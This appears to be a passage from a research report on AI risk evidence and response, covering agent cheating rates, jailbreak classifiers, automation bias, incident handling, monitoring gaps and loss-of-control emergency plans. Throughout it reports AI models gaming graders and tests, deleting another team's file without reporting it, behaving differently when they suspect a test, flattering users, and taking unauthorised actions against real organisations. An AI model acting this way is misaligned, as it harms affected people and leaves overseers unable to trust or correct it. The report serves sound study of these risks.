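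Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models that they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party in each. Across 14 coding tests, o3 sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences among other parties changed little. However, the effect varied between tests, and o3 is now an old model. The experiment also can't show how the public version would have behaved, because that version had safety training.

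Safety training may not fix the problem. If a model already gives the answer its grader rewards, training won't penalize it, and could even teach it more precisely what graders check.

### How much models differ

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary jobs. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the average over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent was asked to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

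| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A range this wide suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable in capable models. Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8 to 63 per cent. The tracker can't show what caused the difference, because it compares finished products that vary in size, training and much else rather than testing a safety measure in an experiment.

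Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that minor cheating should be taken seriously because the same tendency could do more damage where the stakes are higher. In an example from July, OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

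Cheating also makes tests less reliable, because a model that finds a shortcut may appear to have an ability it lacks. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding cheating in all its capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests broke the rules, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs.

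### Filters on dangerous requests

After a model is trained, a separate program can filter its use by reading what users ask and what the model answers, and stopping exchanges that look dangerous. The model may still have dangerous knowledge, but the filter disrupts the mechanism of harm by keeping that knowledge from the user. Every filter also stops some harmless exchanges, and if this annoys too many customers, the company will be tempted to loosen the filter.

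Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved on it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They paid people to attack several designs, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious break if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

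| Design | Serious breaks | Attackers' queries | Breaks per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads question and answer separately | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Reads the answer together with the question | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| The same, with a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

The improvement is less certain than it looks because there were very few breaks. If the first two designs were equally strong and breaks were independent, the second would be expected to suffer three or four of the 15 breaks, since it received about a quarter of the two designs' combined queries. It would suffer two or fewer about 25 per cent of the time by chance.

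The final design flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000, and cost much less to run. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been dangerous, so the share of harmless ones it would stop is no higher than that. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. But experts outside the paid programme found such methods, with substantial effort, against the design with the cheap first check. Anthropic built the filter, chose the questions and ran the tests.

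According to independent figures from Gray Swan, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past the safeguards of various models in one public competition in November 2026. They succeeded in 2.8 per cent of attempts, but only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded at all. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, so if every attempt had been equally likely to work, practically everyone who tried that often would have succeeded at least once. Success evidently depends on the attacker's skill or persistence, so an average rate is a poor guide to what a capable attacker could do.

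These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's, because Gray Swan counts every successful attack as a break, while Anthropic counted only methods that worked on most of its questions. Anthropic's stricter definition is more useful for preventing a catastrophe, because someone making a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions, and one wrong answer could ruin the work.

### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

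A filter prevents harm only if the answers it blocks would have helped someone cause it. AI models do better than experts on many written tests of biology, but making a virus also takes practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can make up for a lack of that skill.

The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without safety filters. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for making a virus, including three core tasks. Nobody taught them how to do the work or told them which materials to choose.

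| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Very few people finished, with or without AI. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. With only nine people succeeding, the trial can't settle whether AI was slightly unhelpful or more than doubled the chances of success.

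The practical barrier was still in place in the summer of 2025. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. But nobody designed or maintains this barrier, and it could weaken as models get better at guiding laboratory work by sight or as laboratories automate more of it. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might want help only with the science. Both are reasons to build strong filters before they are badly needed.

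### Do people catch AI errors?

The same trial shows how hard it is for beginners to notice when an AI model is wrong. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to order the right ones.

Experts too are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice instead of one's own checks. A person may do something wrong because the system recommended it, or overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong.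 The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 to 45 per cent.

Anyone who counts a human reviewer as a layer of defence needs to use the lower figures. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. A planner who assumed that reviewers are right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the AI suggests, would expect both to be wrong in 1 per cent of cases. With the rates from the experiment, both would be wrong in about 2.7 to 4 per cent. The two layers are far from independent because the AI's mistake causes the reviewer's mistake.

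The broadest evidence before 2025 came from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together improved results when the person was better than the AI, but made them worse when the AI was better, which will be the case for more and more work as AI improves.

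Most of those experiments used older systems than today's chatbots, which explain their advice fluently and may be more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. That group scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, which evidently did not make them immune to the errors.

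Human oversight can still be useful. A reviewer who often overrules good advice lowers the team's average accuracy, but may still be worth having if the decision is whether to launch a missile and a delay would do little harm. The studies of average accuracy don't measure the value of this kind of veto. They do suggest that approval is a weak safeguard when the reviewer sees the AI's answer first, has no other source of information and rarely finds a mistake. Reviewers may do better if they have to reach their own view before they see the advice, or if supervisors occasionally plant errors to keep them alert. Both measures take time, and people often use AI to save time.

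### From test results to catastrophic risk

No practical number of tests can show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. If a system fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A thousand perfect runs are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures a day in a system that carries out a million tasks a day. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a disastrous action happens less than once in a billion tasks, a developer would need about three billion perfect runs.

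Testers get round this by measuring something more common, such as cheating or lying, and assuming that the rare danger falls with it, but it may not. If 99 of every 100 cases of cheating were careless shortcuts and one was a deliberate attempt to escape supervision, training that removed only the shortcuts would cut cheating by 99 per cent without reducing the attempts to escape supervision. Maiwald and colleagues face a similar difficulty in biology, where no test yet links a model's score on viral proteins to the risk of an attack.

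A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, and sided with the user. Their examples were chosen to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often this happens. But if it becomes common, test results will reflect how models behave when they believe they are being watched, and a safety method could improve those results without changing how models behave the rest of the time. Developers can make tests more realistic and also monitor models after release.

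People who misuse models adapt to safeguards. Suppose that without safeguards 100 attacks would succeed, 60 using a model that can be filtered and 40 using a model whose weights are public. A filter that stops 90 per cent of the first group prevents 54 attacks and leaves 46. If half of the 54 blocked attackers then switch to the public model and succeed, the total rises to 73, so a filter that was 90 per cent effective in testing has reduced attacks by 27 per cent. The reduction would be larger if the public model were less capable, and smaller if the attackers shared what they learned. Accidents don't adapt to safeguards, so a measured reduction in ordinary faults should carry over to real use better than a measured reduction in successful attacks.

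## Deployed systems: monitoring, rollback and stopping harm under way

Developers can't test for every fault, so some faults will appear only once people are using an AI system. How much harm follows depends on who notices, how quickly they act and whether their action works. Thousands of real incidents provide evidence of how organisations respond. None was a global catastrophe, so they are weaker evidence of how organisations would cope with harm on a much larger scale.

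### What organisations do after an AI incident

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, examined 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each. They used GPT-5-mini to list what people reportedly did after each incident, and it found at least one action in 6,902 articles. It then sorted the responses in 6,893 of these articles into types, with up to five types per article. A formatting fault excluded the other nine.

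The researchers started from the MIT team's 23 subcategories of measures and added nine for responses that the MIT scheme left out or did not separate. The table groups the added subcategories and gives the lowest and highest share across the three databases. One incident can count in several rows.

| Added type of response | Share of classified records |
|---|---|
| Courts, police or regulators took action | 34–45% |
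| Someone investigated the incident | 30–43% |
| Someone limited, suspended or withdrew the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation, or limits on selling the system | 13–16% |
| Training, or support for the people affected | 11–17% |
| The organisation responsible denied or avoided the problem | 3–4% |

The MIT scheme did not list fines and court orders separately because it covered measures an organisation can plan for itself. It included incident response and recovery, but that subcategory held under 4 per cent of the measures the MIT team collected, compared with about 8 per cent of the labels in the two smaller incident databases. The comparison is rough, but organisations may do more of this work than the published guidance suggests.

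Withdrawing the system is less common than legal action, and in some incidents it would have been the wrong response. Five of the records concern lawyers who filed briefs citing nonexistent cases generated by AI tools. Judges fined the lawyers or ordered them to pay costs, and there is no mention in the records of any limit on the tools.

Sometimes a regulator forces the withdrawal. In 2023, after a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service that spring, while maintaining that it had complied with European law.

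News reports give a distorted picture of how companies respond. Journalists can easily find out about a lawsuit but seldom hear that engineers have retrained a model or changed how they monitor it. A company that says nothing rarely makes the news, so avoidance is probably more common than the table shows. Some articles also describe promises in the same words as completed actions.

Sorting the responses also took judgement. When two people independently labelled 300 of the records, they agreed on only 66 per cent of the labels that either of them used. The AI model agreed more closely with each of them, at 76 and 81 per cent. This is good enough for comparing common types of response, but not for relying on any single label.

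Popchanovska and colleagues recorded which responses the press reported, but not whether those responses worked or how long the harm lasted. Duration matters most when somebody is trying to interrupt the harm. Two well-documented failures provide some of the missing information.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's software used fixed rules and was not AI in the modern sense, but it traded much faster than people could follow. RAND's 2024 review puts the firm's August 2012 loss at $440 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which investigated, put it at more than $460 million in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

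The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That old code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never retested the old code. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. An order carrying that signal would therefore make the eighth server run the old code and trade without stopping.

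The SEC's account of 1 August gives the following sequence:

- **8:01 a.m.** An internal system began sending emails that named the error. It sent 97 before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened and the eighth server began flooding it with orders. Senior staff saw a large volume of unexpected shares building up in one of the firm's accounts.
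- **The next 45 minutes.** Engineers searched for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempt at a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began running the old code too, which made the problem worse.
- **About 10:15 a.m.** Knight stopped the orders. From 212 customer orders, the software had made 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

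The failed repair was a rollback in which Knight's engineers restored an earlier version of the software while incoming orders still carried the new signal. An older version is safe only if it works with everything that has changed around it, and a team can't reliably check that for the first time during an emergency.

Disconnecting the software from the market would have required much less understanding, since staff didn't need to know about the eighth server to see that the firm was accumulating billions of dollars of unexplained shares. But Knight had no procedure for such incidents, and the SEC concluded that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

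Automating that decision could have made it even faster. The account in which the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average rate of about $2.5 million a second, the position would have passed the limit in under a second. An automatic stop might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading, because the account also held other positions. But one of Knight's trading groups already used automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies.

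After the orders stopped, Knight still had to get rid of the shares, and the losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). In an earlier incident, in October 2011, one of its trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million after using leftover test data in the live market. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders.

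### GPT-4o's five days

OpenAI's failure in April 2025 unfolded more slowly. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind much of ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a timeline in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched how people used it over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

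Before the release, several expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it did well in automated tests and a small group of trial users liked the update. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Managers weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and went ahead, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. Unlike at Knight, where nobody had read the warnings, OpenAI's managers considered the warning and overruled it, a problem that more monitoring would not have fixed.

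About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company did not publish an estimate of how many the update harmed. The rollback came too late for anyone who had quit a job or stopped a treatment that weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement.

### When a response is fast enough

People can prevent irreversible harm only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

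Knight and OpenAI had trouble with different terms on the left.

| Interval | Knight Capital | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the fault to detection | Almost none | About three days |
| Detection to the first effective action | About 45 minutes | Within about a day |
| Start of the fault to full remedy | About 45 minutes | About five days |
| How the harm built up | Millions of dollars a minute | Gradually, through many conversations |

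OpenAI took far longer but probably came closer to meeting the condition, because a flattering chatbot usually takes time to do serious damage. The condition is also easier to apply to a single event than to harm that builds up. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so stopping after 20 minutes would not have prevented the whole loss but might still have saved the firm a great deal.

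A fast response matters more when the cause of the harm copies itself. Suppose a computer worm starts on one machine and the number of infected machines doubles every hour. It will have infected 32 machines after five hours and 1,024 after ten. Stopping it after five hours instead of ten would cut infections by 97 per cent, whereas halving the response time would cut a loss that grows at a constant rate by only half.

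Planners can also allow more time to stop a system before it does serious harm by limiting how fast it may act. If Knight had capped the growth of its unexplained positions at $10 million a minute, it would have held about $450 million after 45 minutes instead of $6.65 billion. A cap like this doesn't require anyone to predict the fault, but it gives up some of the speed for which the firm bought the system.

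Some actions cause irreversible harm almost immediately. Nobody can recall a missile that has no abort mechanism, or collect a virus once it has begun to spread. Detecting such an action afterwards is too late to prevent the harm, so a safeguard has to be in place before the AI system's decision takes effect. The safeguard could be a person who must approve the action, although automation bias makes this a weak barrier, or a physical limit on what the system can reach.

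### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because the model ran on computers that the company controlled, and users never had a copy. When OpenAI changed the version on those computers, ChatGPT changed for everyone. A company that hosts its model can also block a particular customer, add a filter or shut the model down.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer roll the model back for everyone. People can save the files, run them on their own machines and pass them on. The developer can take down the original download or offer a safer version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. Marketing AI Institute quotes Roetzer as saying, about the GPT-4o episode, that a similar fault in an open-source model would have been impossible to roll back.

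Deleting almost every copy of a dangerous model would not be enough to stop determined misuse. If 10,000 people had copies and 99.9 per cent of them deleted theirs, ten copies would remain, which their owners could duplicate. Companies that rent out computing power could make misuse harder, though not impossible, by refusing to run the model. This would help most with models too large for ordinary machines.

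Theft has the same result, except that the developer may not know it has happened. A rollback after a theft would affect only the honest customers. The developer therefore has to secure the weights before anyone tries to steal them, and has to make the right decision about publishing them the first time. Publication also has benefits, since outside researchers can study the model and defenders can use it. But it rules out rollback, one of the few response measures that have worked in practice, and developers should weigh that loss when deciding whether to publish.

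Even when a developer hosts an AI agent, the agent may send emails, change files or copy itself to another computer before the developer switches it off. Customers may also depend on the current version, so withdrawing it suddenly could interrupt work at a hospital or bank. Developers can reduce that problem by keeping an earlier version ready and testing the switch to it in advance.

### How well developers monitor their own models

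A developer can review a model's activity afterwards or block dangerous actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this distinction and also separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. Later review may be enough for a reversible threat, but an irreversible one calls for blocking. The report's blocking measures include protecting the model weights, reviewing proposed code changes, and sandboxing, which means confining a model to an environment where it shouldn't be able to reach anything outside.

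Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. It considered its safeguards likely to prevent catastrophe from misalignment it knew about, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined these claims in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out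 of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusion, so a critical finding in it deserves some weight despite the veto. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are low, that reason weakens with each more capable model, and better monitoring will have to replace it.

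Several recent failures support the doubts about detection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records for METR.

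Anthropic then searched 481 million records. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each of those 9.2 million records would need more than 17 years, working day and night. Developers therefore need AI models to do most of the checking, but a checker that resembles the model under review may share its mistakes.

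Faults in the monitoring itself can last even longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site ai.rud.is, says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of one of its classifiers, the automatic filters for dangerous requests. The gap led the company to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk. If a filter stops working, the number of alerts may fall, just as it would if users made fewer dangerous requests. Operators could tell which had happened by occasionally submitting a request that the filter should catch.

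Some failures come from access that people deliberately give a model. In tests by the UK's AISI, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had given it internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests, a precaution that does not depend on a monitor recognising a harmful action in time.

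### Attacks that people run with AI

Monitoring can also interrupt deliberate misuse. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. Over ten days it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. In November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the tool to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It said the attackers had succeeded in a small number of cases.

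The response worked in part because Anthropic hosted the model and could see what the attackers were doing. It came too late for the organisations they had already entered. A ban also can't stop attackers from moving to another company's model, or to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

Many attackers seem to have taken that route by the autumn of 2026. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in, originally written for organisations to test their own defences. They combined it with cheap open models or bought access to hosted models from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers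 a foothold for later use (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

The NCSC found that the attackers had exploited familiar kinds of weakness. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency thought ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This is encouraging, because such practice protects an organisation whichever model the attacker uses, even one that nobody can withdraw.

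However, the finding is an agency's judgement about the attacks it knew of, which are less likely to include those that used an unknown weakness and stayed hidden. "Ordinary" also covers work that many organisations fail to do. Suppose a company has 200 systems connected to the internet and keeps each fully updated 99 per cent of the time. If lapses are independent, the chance that all 200 are up to date at a given moment is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. With only 20 systems connected, the chance rises to 82 per cent. An AI agent that can quickly try all 200 will often find one that is out of date.

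On 1 December the NCSC issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just solved AISI's hardest hacking test, a practice network in which the institute had planted no flaws. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency advises connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours. Good practice may still stop most attacks, but organisations now have to apply it much faster.

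### Repairing software before an attack

An organisation that repairs a weakness before anyone exploits it doesn't have to respond faster than an attacker can act. The repair blocks every pathway that depends on that weakness, whether the attacker is a person, a person using AI or an AI system acting on its own. In RAND's terms, the repair disrupts the mechanism, and nobody has to identify the attacker in advance.

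AI is speeding up this work as well as the attacks. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, also reports Horne's warning that attackers can now find long-neglected weaknesses on a scale that was once unimaginable. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the weakness. Defenders benefit only after they install the update, so the NCSC's advice to do so within hours matters as much as the number of repairs.

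Formal verification goes further than fixing known weaknesses, because a mathematical proof can cover every input within stated limits, not just the inputs somebody tested. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. A computer can check the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

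One of the proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

The 123 libraries are a tiny share of the software that hospitals, banks and power companies depend on, and the number doesn't show how many attacks the proofs will prevent. Each proof covers only the property someone chose to state. It can't stop an employee from giving away a password, or a technician from installing the right program in the wrong place. Knight's new trading code worked correctly on the seven servers that had it, so a proof of that code might have found no fault. The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have found the server that lacked the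 new code and prevented the failure.

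## Emergency plans and exercises for AI incidents

A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't disconnect another company's servers, restart a power grid or negotiate with a foreign government. If an AI incident spread beyond one company, public officials might have to act within hours, which would be very hard without a plan. When RAND's 2024 review called response and recovery "not applicable" to AI, few researchers had studied what such a plan should contain. Several researchers have since drafted parts of a plan, and officials in at least four countries have practised responding to an AI crisis.

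### The first proposals

A few months before RAND's review, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that officials already prepare for terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics without knowing exactly what will happen or when. They worked through three scenarios for the US government: an AI system that speeds up AI research escapes its developer's control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

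In the loss-of-control scenario, some of the company's employees are worried but don't know whom in government to tell, or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, regular government interviews with employees, and inspectors based inside the companies. They also recommended an emergency unit, plans with agreed triggers, regular drills and a clear division of work between agencies. At the time, the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk.

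All this was based on imagined events, and nobody had tested whether the measures would work. Still, some of the ideas have lasted. Two years later, Amodei's own proposals included evaluators inside AI companies.

China has also taken steps to prepare for AI emergencies. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), an international group of experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, called in September 2024 for governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. A Chinese standards committee released a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services that December and the final version in September 2025.

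### RAND's study of loss-of-control emergencies

RAND returned to the subject nine months after its review with *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which covers autonomous, general-purpose AI systems. Somani and colleagues consider loss of control increasingly plausible because researchers have already seen deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models. They found gaps at each stage of an emergency.

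| Stage | What is missing | What Somani and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agreement on which capabilities and warning signs matter; enough independent checks on developers' tests | A shared definition and criteria; more reliable tests; tracking of computing resources |
| Escalation | A clear threshold for an emergency response; a consistent approach across companies | Escalation procedures and regular training; possibly mandatory reporting; protection for whistleblowers; coordination between countries |
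| Containment | Proven technical methods for holding a capable AI system | Fast, flexible containment measures and more research on them; secure model weights; safer models and company practices |

In their view, firewalls and malware detection are still essential but may not be enough against a capable AI system. Containment could fail altogether if the system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed, and detection is even harder for open models.

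Most advice on containment concerns prevention. Aligning models, protecting their weights and improving a developer's safety culture all have to happen before an incident, and they don't help an official decide what to switch off during one. The lack of an emergency threshold looks easier to fix, because setting one requires agreement more than new technology.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, wrote a playbook that distinguishes degrees of loss of control. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* set out a scale of warning levels. At level 5, the controls have fundamentally failed, corrections don't work, and people have few ways left to contain large-scale harm. A scale like this is useful only if officials have agreed what they will do at each level.

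### Circuit breakers and escalation

Incidents of the same severity may need different responses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system is working against people. In an accident, several AI systems might interact faster than anyone can follow, and disconnecting them from each other would stop the problem, but an AI adversary could adapt to each attempt to stop it.

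For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings go outside safe limits. Against an adversary, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures. Senior officials would authorise each measure and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

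| Severity | Accident: circuit breakers | Adversary: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0: little effect on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, compulsory human checks | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| Class 1: significant restrictions | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power, with international help |
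| Class 2: widespread shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

The distinction works well for a sudden market crash but less well for a gradual loss of control, which Gruetzemacher also counts as accidental. If a society spends years becoming dependent on AI, it is hard to see what would trigger a circuit breaker.

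A simple calculation shows why officials might automate the small shutdowns but not the large ones. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, q the probability that the shutdown works, H the harm it would then prevent, and C the cost of shutting down. The shutdown is worth its cost if p × q × H is greater than C, or:

p > C ÷ (qH)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that pausing a data centre costs $10 million and has a 50 per cent chance of preventing $10 billion of harm if the alarm is real. The pause is then worth doing if there is more than a 0.2 per cent chance that the alarm is real. If shutting down a national power grid costs $1 trillion and has a 50 per cent chance of preventing $10 trillion of harm, the shutdown is worth doing only if that chance is more than 20 per cent.

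If real emergencies occur once a century and false alarms once a decade, only one alarm in 11, or about 9 per cent, is real. That probability is high enough to justify shutting down the data centre but far too low to justify shutting down the grid. The formula is less useful if the danger is human extinction, because anyone who regards that loss as almost unlimited would have to shut down the grid at the slightest suspicion.

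Gruetzemacher agrees that circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, and would require very strong evidence and the highest political approval to use them there. The paper acknowledges that such evidence may not arrive in time, but leaves the problem of detection to others. The most drastic responses therefore depend on detection, which Somani and colleagues found to be a badly underdeveloped part of emergency planning.

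Stopping an AI system doesn't get rid of it. Copies that survive on other machines could start running again when people reconnect the network. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a stage between containment and recovery, in which security teams find and remove what is left. If they can't be sure they removed everything, they may have to replace equipment or leave some of it disconnected indefinitely.

### Measures of last resort

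The most drastic proposals deal with a rogue AI system that has already spread worldwide. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to fight the rogue one.

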